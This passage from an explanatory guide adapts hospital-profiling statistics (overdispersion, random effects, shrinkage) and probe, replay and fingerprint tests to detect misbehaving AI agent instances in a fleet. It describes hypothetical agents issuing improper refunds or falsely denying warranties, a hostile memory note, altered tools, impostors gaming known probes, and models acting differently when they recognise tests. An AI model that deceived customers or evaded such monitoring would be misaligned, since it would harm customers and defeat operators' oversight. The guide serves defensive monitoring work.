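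Aylin, Bottle and Jarman (2009), of the Dr Foster Unit, which developed the method, defended it in *Monitoring mortality*. They accepted that recording errors affect the ratios but argued that the important question is how large the effect is, and that the two invented hospitals are an extreme case. They are right that the example cannot show how large the bias was in practice, but the real differences in recording were not trivial. The hospital with the lowest ratio had an average illness index of 1.54, while the other three were near or below 1, and Mohammed and colleagues give reasons to doubt that its patients were that much sicker.

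Mohammed and colleagues acknowledge that an interaction can arise from bias, but also from a hospital really treating one kind of patient worse, and that no statistical test can tell these explanations apart. Telling them apart requires investigating how the hospital records and admits its patients.

The test gives a hint that Instance B's conduct really is different. Across the fleet, the judge flags disputes six times as often as routine enquiries. If 300 of B's disputes had been counted as routine enquiries, they would raise the routine flag rate, and the judge would flag disputes only about 3.4 times as often. B's actual rates are 6% for disputes and 1% for routine enquiries, which matches the fleet's factor of six. But with only six flagged disputes, the operator would need several more months of records to be confident.

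The risk of bias does not mean that raw counts are generally better. *Evaluating non-randomised intervention studies* tested four ways of adjusting for differences between patients and found that none removed the bias adequately. Mohammed and colleagues cite a comparison in which unadjusted results were closer on average to those of randomised trials than adjusted results were. But those studies compared treatments rather than providers, and a raw count would certainly be misleading for Instance A.

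A more practical response is to choose variables whose values don't depend on how each customer records them. Mohammed and colleagues suggest asking whether the recorded value would change if the same patient went to a different hospital. The patient's age would stay the same, but the number of recorded illnesses might change. *Index Blood Tests and National Early Warning Scores within 24 Hours* applies this principle in a mortality model that uses blood test results instead of diagnostic labels. The closest equivalent for a fleet is to have one classifier label every customer's first message, instead of using the labels from each customer's software. The classifier's accuracy may still vary by language, as a judge's does.

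What counts as one conversation may also differ between instances. *Predicting hospital mortality among frequently readmitted patients* asks a similar question about whether an admission means the same thing in different hospitals. If one customer's software starts a new conversation after every pause and another's keeps a single thread open for days, their flag rates have different denominators.

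### Did the users change, or the records?

When an instance's recorded mix of work shifts, the operator needs to know whether its users have changed or its records have gone wrong. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) examines this question for conventional prediction models that use tabular data, not for language-model agents. One of its examples is a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. If subscribers really listen to less music, more of them will leave. The model receives similar data if a database fault fills in zeros for people who are still listening, but the number who leave won't rise.

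Leest and colleagues wanted to estimate a model's current accuracy before anyone knows the true outcomes. They first tried existing methods that each assume one of the two explanations. The table shows how far each estimate was from the model's real F1 score.

| What had really changed | Assuming no change | Assuming the users changed | Assuming the records changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The users | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
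| The records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Assuming the wrong explanation was worse than not adjusting at all.

Their own method reproduces both changes in older data with known outcomes. To imitate the change in users, it gives more weight to older records that resemble the current users, comparing them only on variables that the fault has not affected. To imitate the fault, it damages the older records in the same way, for example by deleting the same share of values. It then measures the model's performance on the adjusted data.

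In the music example with missing data, adjustment reduced the average error in estimated accuracy from 13.5 percentage points to 3.0. Combining the two steps usually gave the best estimates, but on a set of loans with missing data, assuming no change gave a slightly better estimate of the F1 score. All the faults were simulated, and in the main tests the researchers assumed that an engineer had already identified them. The method's errors grew when several faults occurred together and it was given information about only some of them.

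An operator could use the same idea to check Instance B. Suppose the logs show that the bookshop's software drops the "dispute" label from three-quarters of the conversations that should have it. The operator can delete the same share of dispute labels from the other instances' records and recalculate the flag rates. Some of the peers' disputes are then counted as routine enquiries, so the expected flag rate for conversations labelled routine rises from 0.5% to about 0.9%. B's expected number of flags rises from 12.5 to 20, and its ratio of actual to expected flags falls from 2.0 to 1.25. This works only if the logs record such failures, which is a good reason to store details like the version of the labelling software with every conversation.

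### Instances without counterparts

Every method here uses well-behaved instances to learn how a given kind of conversation should turn out. Some instances do work that no other instance does, so there is nothing to compare them with. A regression will still produce an expected count for them, which makes the problem easy to overlook.

Suppose one instance handles refund disputes in Icelandic, and no other instance does. Other instances handle disputes in English, with a flag rate of 3%, and routine enquiries in Icelandic, with a flag rate of 1% compared with the usual 0.5% for routine enquiries. The regression estimates that Icelandic doubles the odds of a flag, so it predicts a rate of about 6% for Icelandic disputes, or nearly 120 flags in 2,000 conversations. There are no records from other instances to check that prediction against. A well-behaved copy would get 60 flags if the judge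 is no worse at Icelandic disputes than at English ones, but it might get 240 if the judge badly misreads angry Icelandic.

The operator should therefore check how much of an instance's work is similar to what other instances do before trusting its ratio. If 1,400 of its 2,000 conversations are of a kind that many other instances also handle, the operator can calculate the ratio for those 1,400 and report separately that the other 30% have no baseline. Leaving out that 30% without reporting it would be dangerous, because no comparison would reveal misconduct there.

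The operator can find some peers by using a broader category. For example, it could compare an instance that handles Icelandic disputes with instances that handle disputes in any Nordic language, though these peers would be less similar. If even that fails, comparing the instance with its own past can still reveal a change. That comparison won't reveal misbehavior that has been present since the instance's first day, so someone who reads Icelandic will have to check a sample of its conversations.

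## How much do sound instances differ after adjustment?

Instance B's 25 flags were a little over 3.5 standard deviations above the 12.5 expected, but that figure is correct only if sound instances with the same recorded work differ only by chance. Their true flag rates will differ too, because no operator records every condition that affects flags. Spiegelhalter (2005), in *Handling over-dispersion of performance indicators*, warned that analysts who ignore this extra variation, called overdispersion, may class a large number of institutions as abnormal.

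### Where the extra variation comes from

Suppose one shop's customers often write sarcastically, and the judge model tends to flag sarcasm. A sound instance there might average 24 flags a month when the operator's model predicts 20, while one at a shop with unusually plain-spoken customers might average 16. Many small, harmless differences like this make the true rates of sound instances vary around the expected value. Each month's counts then vary by chance around those true rates.

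Health researchers often know which factors their adjustment is missing. *Leveraging Neural Networks to Profile Health Care Providers* (2023) compares American kidney dialysis centres using national files that lacked patients' secondary diagnoses, so its adjustment left out many common illnesses. Other missing factors relate to the place rather than the patient. *Robust Privacy-Preserving Models for Cluster-Level Confounding* (2023) gives the example of the local supply of donor organs, which affects a transplant centre's results but is outside the centre's control.

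Overdispersion also arises when events are not independent. In the German prescription data, the average patient received 3.9 prescriptions, and Hirsch and colleagues acknowledge that treating each one as separate may have understated the variation. Similarly, one angry customer might open five conversations with an instance, all of which are flagged, and the chance-only formula would treat them as five independent events.

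Collecting more records does not solve the problem. The instance with sarcastic customers has 24 flags where 20 are expected, an excess of 0.9 standard deviations. With ten times as many records, it would have 240 flags where 200 are expected, an excess of 2.8 standard deviations. That would put it outside the 95% limits even though its customers and conduct were the same.

Xia, He and colleagues (2019), in *Accounting for total variation and robustness in profiling health care providers*, examined death rates at 6,363 American dialysis centres. A test that should have flagged 5% of centres for high mortality flagged 12.1%. It flagged 10.9% of the smallest third of centres and 14.0% of the largest third.

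### Two ways to widen the limits

An operator can measure overdispersion by expressing each instance's deviation in standard deviations and averaging the squares. If the instances differ only by chance, the average should be close to 1. For the 56 German practices, an average up to 1.38 would have been consistent with chance, but Hirsch and colleagues got 32 after adjusting for patients' age, sex, general health and number of medicines. About a quarter of the practices still lay above the upper limits.

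The simpler correction, variance inflation, multiplies the chance variance by this average, usually written *φ*. The control limits become

*p* ± *z* × √(*φ* × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

so they widen by a factor of √*φ* for every instance, large or small. The correction still assumes that all sound instances share one true rate, but treats the records as noisier than the original formula did. It tests whether an instance's count is too far from that common rate for the extra noise to explain.

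A random-effects model instead gives each sound instance its own true rate. The true observed-to-expected ratios follow a bell curve around 1 with a standard deviation of *τ*, which the software estimates from the variation that chance cannot explain. An instance's deviation is then approximately

(observed-to-expected ratio − 1) / √(1/*E* + *τ*²)

where *E* is its expected number of flags. This tests whether the instance's true rate could belong to the usual range among sound instances. The chance term, 1/*E*, shrinks as records accumulate, but *τ*² does not, so the limits never become narrower than the normal spread between instances.

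*Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* (Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues, 2023) applied both corrections to 97,173 heart operations at 41 hospitals in England and Wales. The median hospital had 2,361 operations over three years, and 1.8% of all patients died, so the numbers are of the same order as a month's flags in the invented fleet. Even after adjustment for each patient's risk, *φ* was 4.39. Several hospitals lay outside the chance-only limits, but after variance inflation only two did, one with more deaths than expected and one with fewer.

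Two versions of the random-effects model also flagged the hospital with few deaths, but neither flagged the one with many. In a second dataset of 88 hospitals that treat blocked heart arteries, the three methods flagged seven hospitals between them and agreed on only two. The methods' test results were highly correlated overall, so the disagreements concerned hospitals close to the limits.

Applying the same factor of 4.39 to Instance B widens its limits about 2.1 times. B's deviation falls from a little over 3.5 to 1.7, which is inside the 95% limits, so the operator would no longer flag it.

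This is only an illustration, because heart surgery data can't show how much AI instances vary. Even if the instances varied as much as the hospitals did, the factor would be too large for B, which has fewer expected events than a typical hospital. In theory *φ* is about 1 + *E* × *τ*², where *E* is the expected count and *τ* is the standard deviation between hospitals on a logarithmic scale. One of the random-effects models put *τ* at 0.28, or roughly 28%. A typical hospital had about 42 expected deaths, which gives 1 + 42 × 0.28² ≈ 4.3, close to the measured value. B has 12.5 expected flags, so the same spread gives a factor of about 2.

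The table shows how many standard deviations B is above its expected count under each method. The last column shows the result if B behaves the same way for ten months.

| Method | One month: 25 flags, 12.5 expected | Ten months: 250 flags, 125 expected |
|---|---|---|
| Chance only | 3.6 | 11.2 |
| Variance inflated by 4.39 | 1.7 | 5.4 |
| Random effects with a 28% spread | 2.5 | 3.4 |

With a fixed inflation factor, ten months of records seem to be overwhelming evidence against B. The evidence is weaker under the random-effects model, because a sound instance with unusual customers would also have a high count month after month.

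### Estimates for instances with few records

A random-effects model can also estimate each instance's true ratio:

estimate = *w* × observed ratio + (1 − *w*) × fleet average

where *w* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + 1/*E*). An instance with few expected flags has a small *w*, so its estimate moves most of the way to the fleet average. Statisticians call this shrinkage. With a 28% spread and a fleet average of 1, three instances that each have three times their expected flags get very different estimates.

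| Expected flags | Flags received | *w* | Estimated ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.14 | 1.27 |
| 20 | 60 | 0.61 | 2.22 |
| 200 | 600 | 0.94 | 2.88 |

A sound instance with 2 expected flags has about a 1 in 60 chance of receiving 6 or more, so in a large fleet many such results will be bad luck. Shrinkage allows for this and makes the estimates more accurate on average across the fleet.

Xia and colleagues object that this average hides larger errors where accuracy matters most. Shrinkage slightly improves the estimates for the many ordinary units but makes those for the few extreme ones much worse. In their example, where *w* is 0.8, the formulas imply that shrinkage about doubles the squared error for a unit three standard deviations from the mean.

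Shrinkage does not have to weaken detection, however. In *The Identification of "Unusual" Health-Care Providers From a Hierarchical Model*, Jones and Spiegelhalter (2011) show that dividing a shrunken estimate's distance from the average by the estimate's standard deviation gives the same result as the random-effects test above, because *w* cancels out. Detection suffers when operators rank instances by their shrunken estimates or compare those estimates with a fixed threshold. For example, if an operator investigated only instances with an estimated ratio above 1.5, the smallest instance in the table would need 10 flags, five times its expected number, to be investigated.

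Jones and Spiegelhalter also warn that statistical software may report a different standard error by default, which measures the precision of the estimate of an instance's true rate. A test that uses this standard error checks whether the instance is above or below average, and with enough records nearly every instance will clearly be one or the other. They compared the two tests on infections with the gut bacterium *C. difficile* at 163 English hospital trusts, where 87% of the variation for a trust of average size was not due to chance. The above-average test flagged almost as many trusts as if they had made no correction, whereas the random-effects test accepted the vast majority as normal.

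Chance explained all but 17% of the variation in deaths after heart bypass surgery among 37 New York hospitals, so the random-effects limits were only slightly wider than the chance-only ones. The New York figures came from a sophisticated model of each patient's risk, while the adjustment for infections was very basic. An operator who improves the adjustment can therefore expect to widen the limits less.

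### The cost of narrow and wide limits

Suppose the invented fleet has 1,000 sound instances, each with 20 expected flags, and their true ratios have a 28% spread. Under the chance-only 99.8% limits, an instance stands out at 34 flags. About 37 sound instances would reach that number every month, instead of the two or three that chance alone would produce. Random-effects limits raise the threshold to 43 flags, which brings the false alarms back to two or three but also makes misconduct harder to detect.

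| Instance | Average flags per month | Chance of standing out at 34 flags | Chance of standing out at 43 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, with ordinary customers | 20 | 0.3% | Under 0.01% |
| Sound, with customers who are difficult in unrecorded ways | 30 | 25% | 1% |
| Misbehaving, with ordinary customers | 40 | 85% | 34% |

The narrow limits would repeatedly flag the instance with difficult customers as misbehaving, and the wide ones would miss the misbehaving instance in about two months out of three. Widening the limits cannot separate the two instances, because it only changes how large an excess the operator ignores.

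The choice may also be a default setting in the software. *Good Statistical Monitoring* describes an open-source tool that looks for problems at clinical-trial sites and adjusts for overdispersion by default. An operator who adopted a similar tool could end up with wide limits without having decided to accept a lower chance of detecting a misbehaving instance.

Misbehaving instances can widen the limits further, because the software estimates the spread from the whole fleet. Xia and colleagues simulated 3,000 providers, 5% of which were four standard deviations from the average. Outliers like these raise an ordinary estimate of the spread by about a third. To prevent this, they fitted a bell curve only to the central bulk of the deviations and used its width to set the limits. In the simulation, this method flagged an extreme provider almost as often as one given the true spread. For the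 dialysis centres, the method cut the share flagged from 12.1% to about 6%. But it does not protect against moderate misconduct, which lies within the central bulk.

In the German prescription study, Hirsch and colleagues widened the limits for overdispersion, which cleared roughly 11 of the 56 practices and left only three standing out. A mixed-effects (random-effects) model fitted to individual prescriptions picked out two of those three. This agreement suggests that the calculations are sound, but both methods treat most unexplained variation between practices as normal. The researchers did not investigate any practice individually, so nobody knows whether the cleared practices were prescribing appropriately.

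Dutch intensive-care data suggest that clearing units in this way can hide real differences. Termorshuizen, Brinkman and colleagues (2026), in *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as ‘in control’*, examined 759,498 admissions to 88 units between 2013 and 2023. They gave each unit a separate result for each year, 877 in all. Of these, 671 were within the 95% limits, another 194 were within 99.8% limits widened for overdispersion, and only 12 were outside both.

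The researchers then measured how much a patient's odds of dying depended on the unit. They used the median odds ratio, which compares two patients with the same predicted risk in two randomly chosen units by dividing the higher odds of death by the lower. A value of 1 would mean that the unit made no difference.

| Results included | Median odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Within the 95% limits | 1.13 |
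| Within the widened 99.8% limits | 1.20 |
| All | 1.21 |

Leaving out the 12 results outside the wide limits barely changed the figure, so nearly all the systematic variation was between units that a registry would have called "in control". Some units had high death rates for several years in a row without crossing the wide limits, a pattern that a single year's plot cannot show.

A persistent excess is unlikely to be luck, but it can still have a harmless cause. The Dutch adjustment for illness left out some serious conditions, including chronic lung disease, and a unit that treats many patients with these conditions would have a high death rate every year. Termorshuizen and colleagues did not investigate the causes, and they recommend examining units with a persistent excess more closely before concluding that their care is poor. An operator should likewise keep monthly results for each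 instance and investigate a ratio that stays at 1.4, even if no single month crosses the limits.

### Measuring how much of the variation is harmless

The operator should first look for the missing conditions. *Using funnel plots in public health surveillance* treats statistical correction as a last resort, after adding whatever variables the model lacks. For example, the operator could use a classifier to rate the sarcasm in each customer's first message, and then add the rating to the model. If the spread between instances fell from 28% to 20%, the variance would fall by about half, so customers' style would account for about half of the extra variation. As with disputes, the rating should come from each customer's first contact with the instance.

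Some variation will remain. Xia and colleagues use *λ* for the share of it that is outside a unit's control, and allow for a variance of

1/*E* + *λ* × *τ*²

If *λ* is 0, the limits allow only for chance, and if it is 1, they allow for the whole spread. With a 28% spread, B's deviation is 3.6 when *λ* is 0, 2.9 when it is 0.5 and 2.5 when it is 1. Xia and colleagues point out that *λ* cannot be estimated from the outcome data and suggest relying on expert opinion. Flag counts cannot be used to estimate it either, because an extra flag looks the same whether a sarcastic customer or an improper refund caused it.

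Reading transcripts would provide the missing information, and a study of English hospitals shows one way to do it. In *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*, Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues (2015) had experienced doctors review the records of 100 deaths at each of 34 hospital trusts. The doctors judged that 3.6% of the deaths were probably avoidable. The avoidable share was only 0.3 percentage points higher at trusts with an adjusted mortality ratio of 115 than at those with a ratio of 105, and the difference could easily have been due to chance.

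If all the extra deaths at the trust with the higher ratio had been avoidable, the avoidable share of deaths would have risen by about 8 percentage points. The finding therefore suggests that nearly all the variation in the ratios had causes other than avoidable deaths, although the link would also have looked weaker if reviewers missed many avoidable deaths.

An operator could choose instances from across the range of observed-to-expected ratios and have people read their flagged conversations without knowing which instance each came from. In the invented fleet, a typical instance has 20 flags, of which 8 are real misconduct. Suppose the reviewers look at instances with the same expected count but 40 flags:

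- If they typically find 8 real cases, the 20 extra flags are harmless and *λ* is close to 1.
- If they find 18, about half of the extra flags are misconduct and *λ* is about 0.5.
- If they find 28, all the extra flags are misconduct and *λ* is close to 0.

Reviewing 50 instances with 20 to 40 flags each would mean reading 1,000 to 2,000 conversations. The reviewers would also need to read a sample of unflagged conversations, since the judge may miss more misconduct in some instances than in others. Disagreements between reviewers are another source of error. In the hospital study, reviewers' agreement on which deaths were avoidable had a kappa of only 0.45.

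A review of this kind estimates *λ* for the fleet but does not show whether a particular instance is misbehaving. Similarly, Abel and Lyratzopoulos (2015) argued in *Ranking hospitals on avoidable death rates derived from retrospective case record review* that a British government plan to rank English hospitals using 2,000 case reviews a year was unsuitable for classifying individual hospitals. To find out whether Instance B is misbehaving, the operator would have to read B's own 25 flagged conversations.

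## Can giving every instance the same inputs remove the confounding?

Reading flagged conversations takes people a lot of time, and statistical adjustment works only for conditions that someone recorded. An operator can avoid both problems by sending the same messages to Instance B and a sound copy. Differences between the two copies' customers then cannot account for a difference between their answers.

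In the diagram of confounding, one arrow runs from the customer's reason for writing to the instance. That arrow disappears when the operator chooses the messages, or when a random draw decides which instance gets them. This also deals with conditions that nobody recorded, such as sarcastic customers. Operators can do it in three ways:

- **Fixed probes:** a probe is a fixed test input. The operator sends the same probes to every instance and compares the answers.
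- **Replay:** the operator takes tasks that one instance has already handled and runs them again on a trusted copy.
- **Random routing:** a random draw sends each new customer to one of several interchangeable instances.

A probe also lets the operator know the right answer in advance. Instance C tells customers that their valid warranties have expired, and the judge model misses this because it cannot look up purchase dates. The operator can invent a customer who bought a kettle six months ago with a two-year warranty, add the purchase to the shop's test records, and ask C whether the warranty still applies.

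### The cost of random routing

Random routing works like a clinical trial. Each copy gets a fair sample of the customers, so over enough conversations a real difference in flag rates should reflect the copies themselves. The number of tasks each of two instances needs in order to tell a flag rate of 1% from one of 2% is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

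The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, counting both directions, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 2,000 conversations a month, the test would need all of an instance's work for about five weeks. Telling 1% from 1.5% takes about 7,700 tasks. If many copies share the routing, the operator can compare one copy with all the others combined, which roughly halves the number of tasks needed from that copy. These figures come from a standard formula, not from trials on AI instances.

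Random routing requires the copies to be interchangeable. The furniture shop's instance can't answer questions about a book order, so the method suits a business that runs, say, ten copies behind one chat window. Random routing also sends real customers to an instance that the operator may already suspect of misbehaving.

The operator should randomly assign each customer to a copy once, rather than making a new draw for every conversation, and count all of that customer's later flags against that copy. Suppose C is one of the ten copies. If every conversation gets a new draw, about nine-tenths of the customers C has angered will reach other copies when they write back, and will raise those copies' flag counts instead of C's.

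### Comparing two sets of answers

Because even sound copies word their answers differently, the operator has to send each probe many times and compare the whole spread of answers.

The comparison is simple if the answers fall into a few types. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (Garcia-Lorite and Merino, 2026) uses the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares of each type. It ranges from 0, when the shares are identical, to 1, when no type of answer appears in both sets. Suppose sound copies answer that the kettle's warranty is valid in 95% of runs and expired in 5%, while the shares for C are 20% and 80%. The distance is then (0.75 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.75.

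Longer answers rarely match exactly, so software measures how far apart each pair of answers is, for example with embeddings, and works with averages. The energy distance is

2 × average distance between the groups − average distance within group 1 − average distance within group 2

If answers from the two instances are 0.5 apart on average, and answers within each instance are 0.4 apart on average, the result is 2 × 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2. If both instances draw their answers from the same distribution, the three averages differ only by chance, and the result is close to zero.

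A permutation test checks whether a distance of 0.2 is more than chance would produce. The software pools all the answers, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and calculates the distance again. It repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits that give a distance at least as large as the real one, so if 10 splits in 1,000 reach 0.2, the p-value is 0.01.

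The test doesn't assume a bell curve, but it needs enough answers to produce a low p-value. With three answers from each of two instances, there are only 20 ways to split the six answers into two groups of three. Swapping the groups doesn't change the distance, so at least 2 of the 20 splits have the observed distance, and the p-value can't be lower than 0.1.

### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) began this line of work on language models with *Model Equality Testing*, which tests whether companies that host Meta's Llama models serve the weights Meta published. Their test uses the maximum mean discrepancy, which is closely related to the energy distance, and treats two answers as similar if they have the same text in many of the same positions.

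In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting models altered by quantization or by watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to the text. The researchers then carried out the audit of Llama services mentioned earlier. They tested 31 services from nine companies in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 per test, and eleven failed. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and all its services passed. The researchers disclose the connection.

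The researchers also trained a Llama model further on computer code, and their test could detect the change from how the model continued Wikipedia paragraphs. A change in weights can therefore show up even in responses to unrelated prompts, but a change in one instance's instructions may not, since a line about warranties might affect only answers about warranties.

On a coding test, the distance between two services accounted for only about 39% of the variation in the difference in their accuracy. A large distance is evidence that an instance is different, but the operator still has to find out whether it is doing anything wrong.

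*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models, and found that one service's GPT-5 gave answers statistically different from the official model's. But the researchers caution that a pass does not certify a service, because the test covers only the samples it compares.

### Behavioural fingerprints

Repeating the comparison over time can show when an endpoint, the address through which software reaches a hosted model, has changed. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) does this with a system called Stability Monitor. The system sends an endpoint 800 short requests, repeating each prompt in a fixed set several times, and converts the answers to embeddings, which form the endpoint's fingerprint. Every few hours it takes a new fingerprint, adds up the energy distances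 from the first one across all the prompts, and runs a permutation test.

Frequent testing also raises the risk of false alarms. If an operator ran 24 independent tests a day and acted on every p-value below 0.05, a stable endpoint would have a 71% chance of at least one false alarm each day. Stability Monitor instead accumulates evidence across fingerprints, using a method designed for repeated checks, and reports a change only when the total passes a threshold.

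The researchers tested it by changing a model they hosted themselves while the system took hourly fingerprints.

| What changed | Example | Fingerprints until detection |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | Qwen to Llama | 1 |
| Model version | Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | 1 |
| Serving software | vLLM to Transformers | 1 |
| Precision of the weights | 16-bit to 8-bit | 1 |
| Temperature (how random the choice of words is) | 0.7 to 0.6 | 18 |

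Each change triggered exactly one alarm, but the paper gives no long-run false-alarm rate. Three of the four researchers work at Project VAIL, which built the system.

They also monitored commercial services offering one model, Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct. In November 2025, nearly every fingerprint from the host DeepInfra triggered an alarm, while the service run by the model's creator, Moonshot, triggered none. In December, the system flagged another host, Parasail, which confirmed that it had changed hardware after a machine failed, so the alarm had detected a real change but not misbehavior.

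Their "provider vs the pack" score is the closest of these methods to a comparison across a fleet. It measures the distance between one provider's fingerprint and the pooled fingerprints of all the others, then divides that by the median provider's distance. A score of 2 means a provider is twice as far from the rest as the median provider.

An operator could calculate the same score for each instance, but fingerprinting the invented fleet once would take 800,000 requests. Doing so daily would take 24 million requests a month, compared with two million real conversations, although each request needs only a few words in reply.

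### The same message with different instructions

A larger difficulty is that instances sent the same probe still receive different inputs, because each also reads its own system prompt, tool descriptions and memory. The bookshop's instance and the furniture shop's instance should answer many questions differently, so a sensitive test will find that nearly every instance differs from the rest.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) introduces a successor to Model Equality Testing that needs only one answer per prompt from the service. The test ranks that answer among many from a reference copy, and if the two models are the same, every rank should be equally likely. But honest hosts running the same model can answer the same prompts differently, because they choose different temperatures, add default system prompts and discourage repetition in different ways.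 In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) adapted both tests and set their thresholds high enough to tolerate such differences. With 200 requests, neither test could then detect a host that secretly answered 10% of them with a cheaper model.

Their own method, API-TAIL, relies on the fact that honest settings tend to shift all of a host's answers together, while a substitute model produces a few answers that look out of place. It has three steps:

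1. Measure how surprising each answer's words are to the claimed model, compared with what that model would usually write.
2. Find the single temperature at which the answers as a whole look typical.
3. Count the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising, and compare the count with a threshold from honest configurations.

API-TAIL wrongly flagged ordinary honest services in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. In 13 of 16 settings, it had at least a 69% chance of detecting the 10% substitution. But one service that openly added its own system prompt failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones, and in a fleet, every instance has its own system prompt. Such a test might miss an improper refund, because the same model wrote it and its wording may be typical.

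*FLIPS* (Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues, 2026) treats sensitivity to instructions as an advantage. The method prompts a model to write random sequences of two words, such as "car" and "sun". Models are bad at being random, and their biases depend on temperature, system prompt and quantization as well as on the weights. With 32 requests, the method correctly identified the model's configuration 77% of the time, out of 237 known configurations of 25 models.

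It was much worse at recognising configurations it had never seen, and an altered instance would have one of these. When 10% of configurations were new, it caught 41% of them, and only 23% of its alarms were correct. At those rates, a group of 100 instances with ten altered would produce about 18 alarms, of which about four would be correct.

A fairer comparison pairs each instance with a trusted copy that has the same approved instructions, tools and settings. The operator can then use the instance's real tasks instead of probes.

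### Replay on a trusted copy

If the replay uses exactly the same context, including memory, it tests the weights and the serving software. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, make this very precise by fixing the seed, the number that determines the software's random draws. With the same seed, the trusted copy and the original should choose the same next token (a word or part of one). Small rounding differences still occur, but more than 98% of tokens matched. When a token differs, the score is

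score of the trusted copy's preferred token − score of the token the instance produced

with both scores taken from the trusted copy after adding the same random numbers. Rounding errors usually give small gaps, while altered weights give larger or more frequent ones. The method could tell 4-bit quantized weights from the originals almost perfectly with 300 tokens of output. It doesn't have to generate the text again, since the trusted copy can process the whole recorded answer at once.

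For one of two models, allowing for harmless differences between two kinds of Nvidia chip made the test less sensitive to a small change in temperature.

An instance may be misbehaving even if it perfectly matches a trusted copy given the same inputs. If a hostile note in its memory causes improper refunds, a trusted copy that reads the same note may approve them too. The operator should also run the trusted copy on the task without the note. If it approves the refund only when the note is present, the note is the cause.

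Tasks with tools are harder to replay, because a stock check may return a different number today and a payment must not go through twice. The operator has to record each tool's response and supply it again during the replay. Alimoğlu tried this approach on an artificial three-stage workflow in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026). The method checks the language-model stage by measuring the distance between the embeddings of the original answer and those of new ones. In one early test, two honest answers to the same question were 0.95 apart because the software had picked up settings from the machine running it. Alimoğlu fixed the system prompt and discarded the earlier answers.

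On questions not used to tune the threshold, the method accepted 44 of 45 honest pairs and rejected 104 of 105 mismatched ones. The mismatched pairs were answers to different questions, so they were easy to tell apart. When Alimoğlu fabricated answers to the same question, the method accepted 27 of 29, even with five re-runs for each. An operator who relies on embeddings could therefore miss C's false statements about warranties.

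Replaying conversations creates a further problem, because the customer's recorded second message may no longer make sense if the trusted copy gives a different first reply. Generating only one reply at a time avoids this. OpenAI did so with about 100,000 public WildChat conversations, generating a new final reply from each of five models. For Instance C, the operator should start with the customer's first message, because later messages may already contain C's false claim.

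### What probes miss

Probes can reveal only behaviour they trigger. If an instance misbehaves on a share *φ* of possible inputs, *m* randomly chosen probes all miss it with probability (1 − *φ*)^*m*. If it misbehaves on one input in 1,000, 800 such probes would all miss it 45% of the time. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, makes the related point that test suites may not cover all the uses that could lead a new model to misbehave.

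*ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured missed changes in the tools that agents use, not in models. An outsider can publish a tool that copies a trusted tool's description but returns false results. ProbeID records a trusted tool's answers to a bank of up to 512 probes, then sends some of those probes again later and compares the answers. With enough probes, it could detect eight of ten altered tools. The other two passed regardless of the number of probes, because no probe in the bank triggered the changed behaviour.

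The researchers also ran an agent on 16 tasks that involved altered tools. False results reached the agent in 15 tasks without ProbeID and in nine with it. All nine remaining errors came from the two undetectable tools. One of these worked on data that the agent had stored earlier, but the probes queried data that did not exist. The agent appeared to complete every task, so its success rate did not reveal the false results.

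Even when probes trigger the behaviour, the test may treat the difference as chance. The researchers altered 22 tools to give wrong answers on one input in twenty, and the test missed 14 of them. A bank of 512 probes should include about 26 such inputs, but the test allowed for more variation than that. After seeing these results, the researchers added a more sensitive version, which caught such changes.

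Keeping the probes secret also matters, because an impostor that knows a fixed set of probes can answer those correctly and cheat on everything else. If the operator secretly picks 32 probes at random from a larger bank, an impostor that answers 90% of the bank correctly has about a 3% chance of passing them all.

A probe can miss misbehavior that depends on an instance's memory, just as it can miss misbehavior that depends on a tool's stored data. A probe in a fresh session can't show how an instance behaves after months of taking notes. The operator can copy the instance together with its memory and probe the copy, which also keeps the probe out of the original's notes. Probing the copy still would not expose an instance that approves improper refunds only for one particular customer.

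### When a model recognises a test

A well-chosen probe can also fail because the model recognises it as a test and behaves differently. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark that measures how well models recognise tests, explains that this can make a model look either better or worse than it is. A model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it has concluded that its actions have no real consequences.

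Current models often have the information they would need to tell a test from deployment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activations of six models. The classifiers separated test prompts from deployment prompts with a score above 0.7 for every model, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This does not show that the models act on the difference. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) describes two common cues that a prompt is a test: a rigid format, such as multiple choice, and a resemblance to published benchmarks. Operators who reuse a standard test set as probes may supply both cues.

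Evidence is mixed on how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. OpenAI reports that test recognition has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were being tested behaved much the same as before. *A Calibrated Instrument* still calls test recognition "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument".

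Developers can check how often a model mentions being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the rate in safety tests with the rate on deployment prompts and finds them similar except in a test of jailbreaking. It also notes that a model may recognise a test without saying so.

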